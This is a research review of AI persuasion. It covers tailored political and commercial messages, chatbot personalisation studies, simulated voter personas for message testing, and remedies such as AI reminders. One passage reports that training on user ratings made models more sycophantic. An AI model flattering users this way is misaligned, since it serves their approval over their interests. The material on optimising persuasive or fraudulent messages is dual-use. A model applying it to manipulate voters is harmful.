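Tailoring can help only if different messages work best on different people. If `e(m, x)` is the effect of message `m` on person `x`, the most a campaign can gain by choosing a message for each person is

`mean over x of [max over m of e(m, x)] − max over m of [mean over x of e(m, x)]`

The benefit of tailoring is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of giving everyone the best single message. The benefit is zero if the same message works best on everyone.

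In the invented figures below, half the voters care most about animals and half about food prices.

| Message | Effect on voters who care about animals | Effect on voters who care about prices |
|---|---|---|
| Animals suffer under the present rules | 8 points | 6 points |
| The new rules would cost shoppers very little | 5 points | 7 points |

Sending everyone the message about suffering has an average effect of 7 points, and giving each voter the right message raises this to 7.5. But if the campaign's profiles put each voter in the correct group with probability `q`, the average effect of targeting is `5.5 + 2q`, which is better than sending everyone the same message only when `q` is above 75%.

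Personality profiles may not be that accurate. Peters and colleagues studied a chatbot that secretly assessed its users' personalities. At the correlation they found, the chatbot would place only about 65% of people on the correct side of the average for a trait. Based on these figures, a campaign would do better to ignore such profiles.

### A direct test with GPT-4

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared tailored messages with general ones from the same model. Their 8,587 US participants reported ten attributes, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words supporting a position on one of four political issues. Its prompt contained one to nine of the participant's real attributes, one to nine false ones, or none. A control group read no message.

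The table gives the increase in support compared with the control group, in percentage points.

| Issue | Untailored | Tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, messages tailored to people's real attributes did 1.7 points better than messages tailored to false ones, but 1.4 points worse than untailored messages. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern shows how an experiment without an untailored message could make tailoring look useful when it isn't. Digital privacy was the only issue on which tailored messages did better than untailored ones, and there the false attributes worked just as well as the real ones.

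Giving GPT-4 more of the reader's attributes did not reliably make its messages more persuasive either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or stereotyped their members.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The p-value of 0.226 implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result was inconclusive and repeated that better models or other methods might use personal data more effectively.

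### Matching personality

The best-known claims for personality targeting came from Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US election. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) say these claims were most likely exaggerated, but they found that matching a political ad to the reader's personality made it seem slightly more persuasive.

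Their four UK studies, each with between 440 and about 800 participants, focused on openness to experience, a trait that includes a liking for novelty and self-examination. Participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political ads from 1 to 5. Each unit of mismatch between reader and ad lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 for real Facebook ads and by 0.03 for ads that ChatGPT had reworded. For ads reworded by the older GPT-3, the effect was 0.01 and not significant.

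Simchon and colleagues estimate from a simulation that matching ads to personality would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. The simulation counts people as persuaded when their rating of an ad crosses the midpoint of the scale, but someone can find an ad fairly persuasive and still vote as they had planned. Simchon and colleagues defend the measure with a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but that leaves more than four fifths of the variation unexplained. The studies of reworded ads also compared only a version for people high in openness with one for people low in it, without a neutral version.

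In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) also mostly tested matching. For example, extraverts tended to prefer an iPhone ad that an OpenAI model had written for extraverts over one it had written for introverts. Only the last of their four studies included a generic ad. In that study, ChatGPT wrote ads for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers, tailored to whichever of three personality traits was most distinctive for each of the 297 participants. The table compares the ratings of people who saw a tailored ad first with those of people who saw a generic ad first.

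| Product | Gain in rated effectiveness, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Gain in stated willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend in Rome | 0.43 | $117 |
| Sneakers | 0.17 (not significant) | $5 (not significant) |

The $117 gain for Rome is sizeable, though nobody had to pay for the trip. But the generic ad was probably not the best that ChatGPT could write. Its prompt was "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", whereas Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to make its general messages as persuasive as possible. In the examples that Matz and colleagues print, the generic ad has about 70 words and the tailored ones have between 90 and 120, so some of the gain may come from a fuller description of Rome rather than from the tailoring.

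Telling people about the targeting did not seem to protect them from these effects. In another of the studies by Matz and colleagues, participants' preferences for matching ads did not change significantly when they learned that AI had written the ads for particular personalities. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), targeted political ads remained more persuasive than non-targeted ones when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting.

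### GPT-4 against human debaters

One often-quoted figure makes tailoring look much more powerful. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents anonymised personal information about the person they were debating. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than human debaters did. If a human debater had a 50% chance of success, GPT-4's would be about 64%.

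This figure combines the effect of tailoring with everything else GPT-4 did better than the human debaters. Later papers sometimes obscure this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the comparison as one with "a persuader operating without personalization data", which readers could easily take to mean GPT-4 without the data. The 2026 study can't separate the two effects either, because all the persuasive messages participants received from a model were personalised.

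### Facts, training and personal data

The most precise estimate comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political positions. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

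The researchers gave some of the models personal information in one of three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt, trained models on earlier conversations together with such information, or used it to choose between possible replies. The last two methods also used nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. On average, personal information added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

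| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, for two open models | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of one message from GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

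A reward model here is a second model that predicts how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies will be, so the software can send the one predicted to be most persuasive. The figure for computing power is an association across models. OpenAI had post-trained the two versions of GPT-4o differently.

Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so personal information added about as much as one or two more claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A campaign can thus make a chatbot more persuasive without collecting any personal data, but the chatbot's claims become less accurate.

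People reveal personal information as they talk to a chatbot. If the vegetarian says she worries about small farmers, even a chatbot without a profile of her can respond to that worry. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing something about her beforehand, not the whole value of adapting to her. Such tailoring may be part of why a conversation persuades more than a single message.

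The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025, and today's models are far more capable. They may be better at using a profile, but they can presumably also write better general messages. Tailoring becomes more valuable only if tailored messages improve more than general ones.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Matz and colleagues found that people rated matching messages as more effective even when they saw only one message on each topic, but they were not significantly more willing to spend or donate money. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar pattern in studies that varied a chatbot's emotional language or personality. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their decisions to donate to charity.

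Whether tailoring helps also depends on the subject. An ad for a weekend in Rome can emphasise nightclubs to one traveller and museums to another, but there may be fewer ways to vary the case for NATO. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research by Tappin and colleagues, who found that targeting human-made political messages by demographic and political attributes had an advantage, but only on some issues.

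Better personal data might help, since age is a weak predictor of a person's views on sanctions. But data quality probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participants' own reasons for their opinions and still found an effect of less than one point. Conversation doesn't explain it either. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that attitudes shifted by 2.5 to 4 points, but neither microtargeting nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

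Small studies can also exaggerate the effects they detect. In the Rome experiment, which divided 297 people between two ads, a difference had to reach about 0.23 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is smaller, an experiment of that size will usually miss it, and any significant estimate will be too large. If journals also prefer significant results, the average effect across published studies will be too high. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to measure a small effect with reasonable precision.

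Newer experiments on donations suggest that it matters how well a tailored message fits its recipient. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. The researchers think the messages in the second study suited their recipients better. In both studies, wrongly tailored appeals did worse than generic ones. A charity with unreliable profiles could therefore raise less money by tailoring its appeals than by sending generic ones.

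Personal details may be more useful to fraudsters than to campaigns. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants rated fraudulent workplace emails that a language model had written with four levels of personalisation. They found the most personalised emails more convincing than the least personalised ones and were more likely to say they would click. But incorrect or vague details made people suspicious. Only the most personalised emails mentioned a co-worker, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from that. The researchers also told participants what the survey was about and did not measure real clicks.

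A co-worker's name in such an email helps a stranger pass for somebody the reader can trust, rather than supporting an argument. The political experiments did not test this use of personal information, so their small effects are no reason to expect that tailored fraud will also work only slightly better than generic fraud.

### Five days of personalised advice

Over-personalisation means using more about a person than a task needs, or using it to serve someone else's aims. Its effects might build up too slowly for experiments with a single message to detect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for such effects by having 992 participants talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each participant was randomly assigned a chatbot that remembered nothing from day to day, one that received summaries of their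 earlier conversations, or one that received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about their personality and life.

People noticed the personalisation, but it changed little. As the days passed, all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent and useful, at about the same rate. On the final day, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants judged the suggestions. The groups with personalised chatbots did not accept significantly more of the impossible uses.

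On the first day, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to follow the advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. This can't explain the memory group's result, because that group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues also note that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to personalise, which may account for the difference. They estimate that the questionnaire group had closed about half of its gap by the fifth day.

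Memory may also have encouraged disclosure. The number of personal details participants revealed rose in every group, but faster in the memory group, although that group did not report more intimate conversations. The evidence is tentative because this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the average number of details over the five days (3.34 with memory and 3.04 without personalisation) did not differ significantly after correction for multiple testing.

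The study covers only part of the concern about over-personalisation. The chatbot was not selling a product or promoting a candidate, and it was instructed not to speculate beyond what participants had said about themselves. Five days is also short compared with the years somebody might use ChatGPT.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe a longer-term 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which some chatbots could draw on earlier conversations. This personalisation made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and to think of AI as conscious. It had no measurable effect on how appealing they found the chatbot or on their social and emotional health.

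### Training a model on one person's preferences

A company can also personalise a model by training it on a user's ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* with 530 people from 52 countries, who had rated chatbot replies for an earlier study in 2023. Each participant talked to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. The table shows how the versions were rated compared with the ordinary one.

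| Version | Difference in rating, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with an adjustment for the individual | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | +4.3 |
| Given a description of the user in the prompt | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement came from training on the whole group's ratings, and the rest came from adjusting for the individual. Describing the user in the prompt made the model less popular than the ordinary version. This seems to be largely because it wrote shorter replies. For every 100 extra characters in a model's opening reply, the odds that a participant would choose it were 1.57 times as high. The same preference for length could have helped the longer tailored ads for Rome.

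Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, by about half a point on ten-point scales. Participants rewarded both traits. But this happened in models trained on ratings in general, so a company doesn't need to study a particular user to produce a chatbot that flatters them. The experiment measured which chatbot people liked, not whether it changed their minds. The results still suggest that a system can learn to please people in ways that may be bad for them over time.

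### How many votes could tailoring change?

A small average effect can matter if it reaches enough people. The number of votes that tailoring changes is roughly

`people reached × added effect of tailoring × share of the effect that persists`

Suppose that a million voters have a persuasive conversation with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of 0.43 points is for agreement, not votes, so converting it to votes requires assumptions. If people's agreement is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and tailoring moves everyone by an extra 0.43 points, then 0.43% of them, or 4,300 people, will cross the midpoint. This calculation counts each of them as a changed vote.

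In the first of the three experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Taking 40%, and assuming that the effect of tailoring fades at the same rate, gives

`1,000,000 × 0.0043 × 0.4 = 1,720 votes`

If all these people switch sides, the margin changes by 3,440 votes, because one side loses every vote that the other gains. That could decide a very close election. By the same calculation, a million conversations without tailoring would change 34,000 votes, so a campaign that could hold that many would have most of its influence without using personal profiles.

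Getting people to talk to the chatbot is much harder. Participants in the experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues say attention is perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion outside a survey. If the campaign contacts a million voters and only 2% have the conversation, tailoring changes 34 votes instead of 1,720. Some of those people will not vote, and the opposing campaign may also use a chatbot.

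Collecting the data could even lose votes for the campaign. Tailoring raises the average effect from 8.5 to 8.93 points, so the campaign ends up worse off if personal questions drive away more than about 4.8% of the people who would otherwise have talked. But a tailored invitation might persuade more people to start a conversation. Experiments that pay everyone to take part can't measure this.

Personal data may be more valuable for deciding whom to contact than for deciding what to say. In the average condition that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, conversations moved participants by 9.4 points overall, but moved those who initially disagreed with the position by 15.2 points. This 5.8-point difference is more than 13 times the effect of tailoring. A campaign that used its profiles only to choose whom to contact could send everyone the same message, and a test of tailored wording would not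 measure that use of the data. However, opponents might be less willing to talk to the campaign's chatbot, and many could move 15 points and still be opposed.

### Tailoring for the recipient's benefit

The same methods could help people do things they already want to do, such as exercise or save money. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 702 experimental tests, most of them older than today's chatbots, in which matching messages to people's motives had a small positive effect (a correlation of 0.17). Results with language models have been less encouraging so far. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write one message about exercise for people who focus on achieving good outcomes and another for people who focus on avoiding bad ones. Participants showed no significant preference for the message that matched their focus. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field,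 describes a personalised chatbot that did not change people's environmental behaviour significantly more than unpersonalised versions did, although tests with simulated users had suggested it would.

Tailored messages may work better for other beneficial uses. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) is about replies to abusive posts online, which can work better when they respond to the particular context. It cites Costello and colleagues, who used conversations with a language model to reduce belief in conspiracy theories and found that the effect lasted.

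Persuasiveness is also the wrong measure for much health advice. Walking for an hour a day suits many people but not a man with a broken ankle. If a chatbot knows about the ankle and suggests exercises he can do sitting down, he benefits even if he finds the advice no more convincing than the standard leaflet. The experiments above provide little evidence about this benefit, because they measured how far a message moved people towards a position or product someone else had chosen.

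A health service could give this kind of advice without a secret profile by asking the man what stops him from exercising and using his answer only for that purpose. Participants in *PRISM-X* found personalisation more acceptable when it was based on what users state or rate themselves (an average score of 74 out of 100) than when it was based on information such as demographics, chat history or psychological characteristics (52.5).

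## Can simulated survey respondents be used to design targeted messages?

To find out which of twenty draft messages about farm animals work, and on whom, a campaign could show them to real voters or ask a language model how thousands of survey-derived personas would react. Rupprecht and colleagues, who built the German persona collection, warn that people could exploit such collections to "pre-test and optimize targeted political or manipulative messaging". The danger depends largely on how well simulated reactions predict real ones.

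### Draft, simulate, select

A person or a model drafts several messages. A model then estimates how each persona would answer a question after reading each draft, and software keeps the drafts that do best with each group of voters. The campaign can revise those drafts and repeat the test.

Doing this with people is expensive because the differences between messages are usually small. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the campaign wants an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two messages at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about

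`2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² = 9,800`

people per message, or 196,000 for all twenty drafts. A simulation needs no recruitment or payment, takes much less time, and keeps the drafts secret from the public until the campaign has chosen one.

Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists already use Aaru, a company that simulates pools of voters with AI agents, to poll the agents and predict how real voters will respond to ads. Users said it was much faster and cheaper than polling real people. They also said it was good at modelling the voters of a particular area, but Axios gives no comparison with real voters to confirm this.

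### Answers and effects

A simulation can be used to predict a population's answers, an individual's answers or the effect of a message, and it can be accurate for one of these but not another. Suppose 48% of simulated voters support a policy without a message and 52% support it with the message, while the true figure is 50% in both cases. Each estimate is off by only two points, which would be respectable for a poll, but the simulation shows a four-point effect that does not exist. Another simulation might overestimate support by ten points in both cases and get the effect exactly right.

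### How well do personas reproduce public opinion?

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) popularized simulated survey samples. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), the researchers gave GPT-3 detailed backstories and compared the resulting "silicon samples" with real survey respondents' answers.

Later tests have had mixed results. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets and found that even the best had limited ability to simulate people, though larger models did better. The German personas did fairly well given how little data they needed. On 13 of 27 questions, Llama 3.3 with short personas came closer to the real distribution of answers than a random forest trained on up to 512 respondents, even though Llama was given no answers to those questions.

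Fröhling and colleagues studied when personas help, using six models and four surveys from Germany and the United States. Persona prompts worked better on questions that divide people than on questions that most people answer alike. Prompts without a persona worked better on the questions that most people answer alike. This suits a campaign, which mostly cares about contested questions. But the study included only the most and least contested questions in each survey, and it measured answers, not reactions to a message.

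Rupprecht and colleagues compared 500 personas from a representative sample with 500 from the highest income class, 500 conservatives and 500 students. All four sets came about equally close to the opinions of the German population. This is a bad sign for targeting, because if a model gives similar answers whether it plays rich people or students, a campaign can't use it to work out what to say to each group. The conservative personas, however, differed most from the representative ones, so the model responded more to stated political attitudes than to income or student status.

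Recent results for particular groups are worse. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. They were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, such as people with low incomes or less education. A campaign would therefore have understood these groups better by assuming they gave the average answer than by relying on the simulations.

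Simulating individuals more closely doesn't reliably solve the problem. Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations predicted people's survey answers quite well, but *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which digital twins did not replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

### Can a simulation predict what a message will do?

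The most encouraging evidence comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, and the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

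The version published in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. It also systematically overestimated effect sizes, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology.

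A high correlation across 70 experiments may partly reflect an ability to predict which subjects people are easily persuaded about. A campaign has a harder task, because all its drafts are about the same subject. Megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome, are closer to that task. In 15 of them, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

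According to Bickley, Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested a harmful use, examining whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts may still help somebody choose the most effective ones from an existing set.

In other studies, simulated effects were also too large. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested reworded news articles on Republicans and on 176 simulated participants, each given the age, gender, race and media trust of a real one. The rewording made the real Republicans more receptive, but the model overestimated the effect. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) simulated an experiment on how news stories affect support for government spending. Among real participants, stories moved opinion on their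 own topic by 0.10 standard deviations, while a recent Qwen model predicted 0.64. The model did reproduce which stories affected support for which kinds of spending, with a correlation of 0.85.

If a model doubled every effect, the best draft would still rank first. The exaggeration matters more when a campaign is deciding whether tailoring is worth the effort, since real people's responses suggest that tailoring adds very little.

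Realistic simulated answers are also a poor guide to whether a model estimates the effects of messages correctly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages and exercises about climate change. They compared three small language models with two ordinary regression models fitted to real answers.

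| | Average error in individual answers | Average error in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regression models | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted answers almost as well as the regressions, but their errors in predicting effects were about twice as large. Adding examples from similar respondents to the prompt made the simulated answers more realistic but the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. A campaign that chose its prompt by checking simulated answers against a poll could therefore have picked one that was worse at predicting effects.

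The largest errors were in predicting actions rather than opinions. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with environmental action among real participants (0.11), but much more strongly in the simulation (0.39). When Li and Ji rewrote some of the interventions to argue the opposite, the predicted effects on belief fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern. These errors are a serious weakness for a campaign that wants people to vote or donate. Larger models may do better than the ones Li and Ji used, which were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

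### Caricature and flattening

To be useful for targeting, a simulation must also predict how a message's effect differs between kinds of people. Statisticians call these differences interactions. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments, and it recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

Simulations tend to exaggerate what sets a group apart (caricature) and remove the variety within it (flattening). Rupprecht and colleagues cite Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), who found that simulations of political and marginalised groups drift towards caricature, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who found that models misportray and flatten demographic groups.

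Both problems persist in newer models. Bang and colleagues asked models to answer questions from three US surveys as Democrats, Republicans and independents. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones, and opinions within each party varied less than among real respondents. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol produced the most extreme results, which may be partly because it answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other models answered them one at a time. Answering them together could encourage consistency.

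*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports similar results from the Pew Research Center. Simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. A companion article, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), adds that the errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Bickley notes that Ashokkumar and colleagues' predictions of effects, by contrast, were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. So a model that gets a group's opinions wrong may still predict its reactions accurately.

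In the invented example below, the message about animal suffering works best on both groups of voters, but a simulation triples the difference between them.

| Message | Real effect on voters who care about animals / prices | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Animals suffer under the present rules | 8 / 7 points | 9 / 6 points |
| The new rules would cost shoppers very little | 5 / 6 points | 4 / 7 points |

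If the campaign followed the simulation, it would send the message about costs to voters who care about prices. If the groups are equally large, this targeting would reduce the campaign's average effect from 7.5 points to 7, even though the simulation predicted the average effect of both messages exactly.

Models can also add stereotypes that nobody put in the prompt. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models the answers to a personality questionnaire and had them invent a matching person. About 99% of GPT-4o's characters were white and almost none were conservative. When the researchers raised the score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and impulsiveness, the share of non-binary characters rose from 29% to 89%. Personas based on surveys avoid some of this because they state real respondents' characteristics, but the model must still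 guess whatever the survey left out.

Small changes in wording or layout can also change the results. Rupprecht and colleagues warn that simulated answers can depend on the position of an answer option. The order of options also affects real respondents, but not necessarily in the same way. A campaign can check for this by shuffling the options and running the simulation again. If a different draft wins, the first result was probably due to the order of the options.

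### Who changed their mind?

If 60 of 100 simulated voters switch to "agree" when a message is added to the prompt, the message has changed the probability the model gives that answer, but it has not persuaded anyone. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, calls it a fallacy to attribute beliefs or attitudes to a model just because its answers resemble a person's.

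Treating personas as people also leads to a statistical mistake. With 10,000 real people in each of two groups, and the standard deviation of 25 points used above, the 95% margin of error for an effect is about 0.7 points. The formula gives the same margin for 10,000 personas per group, but all their answers come from one model. If that model overestimates the effect by five points, adding personas will narrow the margin without reducing the five-point error.

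Some researchers have concluded that a model should count as a single participant. Lin regards this as another form of anthropomorphism, because it treats the model as one mind with one point of view, even though the model can imitate a teenager or a pensioner. A simulation of 10,000 personas is one model's forecast, rather than 10,000 opinions or a single opinion, and its accuracy has to be tested against real people.

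### Should simulations replace human participants?

Lin rejects replacing human participants with models for several reasons. Developers train models to be accurate and helpful, not to answer like an average person. A match with human data doesn't show that the model works as people do. Prompts such as "Black woman" treat a varied group as if it had one fixed character. Lin also points out that researchers must check simulated results against human data before applying them to people, and if they have to collect that data anyway, the simulation hasn't replaced the human participants.

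In a position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis and colleagues (2025) defend the method but concede many of the same problems. Stanford University (2025) reports that Anthis sees models' answers as often biased, sycophantic or less varied than people's, and as generalising poorly to new settings. But Anthis found the results of fairly crude methods encouraging and thought another year of work could bring substantial improvements. More than a year later, Bang and colleagues have made simulated opinions more realistic by giving each persona some stable disagreements with its party. This reduced the exaggerated effects of news stories, but the effects remained several times too large.

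The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lin accepts simulation as a supplement to human research, and Fröhling and colleagues, who develop these methods, caution against replacing human respondents entirely. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers still have little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about people.

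The answer depends largely on what the simulation is for. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is baffled by the enthusiasm for silicon samples (simulated respondents), but sees nothing wrong with using a model to predict something that can later be counted, such as votes. A poll, by contrast, is supposed to measure what people think now. In Tech Policy Press' *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Claudio Novelli discusses guidelines that make a similar distinction. They advise against using simulated focus groups to find out how people make sense of politics, and treat message testing as a separate use.

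A campaign choosing between drafts needs only a forecast of how people will respond, so it doesn't matter that personas have no opinions. Lin's dilemma is also less of a problem, because the campaign can use a simulation to cut twenty drafts to three and test only those on people. By the earlier calculation, that takes 29,400 participants instead of 196,000, but the campaign could discard the best draft if the simulation underrates it.

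The risk of misuse depends on how much a simulation adds to what a campaign could do without one. If GPT-4 ranks messages about as well as a panel of experts, a well-funded party that already employs such experts gains mainly speed. A small group spreading vaccine scares gains more, because it can get a comparable ranking for very little money. The evidence that simulations can do this is much stronger for choosing one message for everyone than for choosing a different one for each kind of person.

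## Which design changes and laws reduce these risks?

A ban on profiling would not stop a campaign that uses simulated voters to pick one message for everybody, because the campaign needs no profile of the people who receive it. Other remedies have similar gaps. Removing a chatbot's name does nothing for the user's privacy, and a chatbot with excellent privacy settings can still give a confident wrong answer. Researchers have proposed many more remedies than they have tested.

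### Making chatbots less human-like

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 papers on human-like systems. Eleven of them proposed changing what a system writes, for example by removing "I" or adding "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Only five of those tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism.

The researchers then asked 350 US adults to rewrite chatbot replies to make them less human-like. Two people assessed each of 700 replies, and at least one found something human-like in about 80% of the replies. Some objected to expressions of concern. Others thought a long answer, or even the words "Confidence: 100%", suggested a mind.

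Freire and colleagues suggest a banner that warns users when confidence in a reply is low. The warning could help prevent overreliance by making people more careful, but it might also make the chatbot seem more human to some of them. Freire and colleagues would judge a remedy mainly by the harm it prevents, which favours the banner here.

Removing a single human-like cue may achieve little. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,256 people each saw one of eight versions of a financial-advice chatbot. The versions differed in name (a human one or "bot#15789"), picture and writing style. Human-like writing made the chatbot seem more human, a photo of a person had a smaller, borderline effect, and a human name alone had none. The design explained only 1.6% of the variation in people's ratings. Like the earlier experiments on warmth and the word "I", this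 suggests that a company would have to change its chatbot's whole manner, and that manner may be what users like about it.

Freire and colleagues also describe a proposal by the philosopher Jonathan Birch to let users adjust a chatbot's personality, so that they notice it is a construction. Participants in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) could adjust their chatbot's personality, but they often still treated it as a human partner, and their trust in automation rose. They might have anthropomorphized the chatbot more without these controls.

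### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

New York requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. State legislator Alex Bores defended the idea in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people can know they are talking to an AI and still begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disagree in an opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They point out that people form strong attachments to chatbots they know are not human. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and confiding can deepen attachment, so a reminder might strengthen the bond. It could also make a lonely person feel more alone. They fear that, in the worst case, someone might think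 of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They cite a young person who expressed such a wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

Their paper did not test reminders, and one death cannot show how often reminders would do harm. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of 16 people in relationships with AI companions, offers some indirect support. Participants often experienced safety restrictions as a break in the relationship. One said that a companion might turn a user down very gently, "but it still hurts". However, a refusal is more painful than a notice. Four of the 16 had either wondered whether they could share a reality with their companion, in this life or the next, or firmly believed they could. These users have the most to learn from a reminder, but they may also be the most at risk from a badly timed one.

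Other researchers think reminders could help. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that some users don't know chatbots aren't real, and a notice could correct that mistake. But the mistake seems to be rare among people who deliberately start a conversation with a chatbot.

Telling users that a chatbot is an AI may have little effect on how they respond to it. In a randomised experiment on political persuasion, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, while another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Almost everyone in the second group remembered the label, but it did not measurably change how warmly they felt towards the chatbot or how much it persuaded them.

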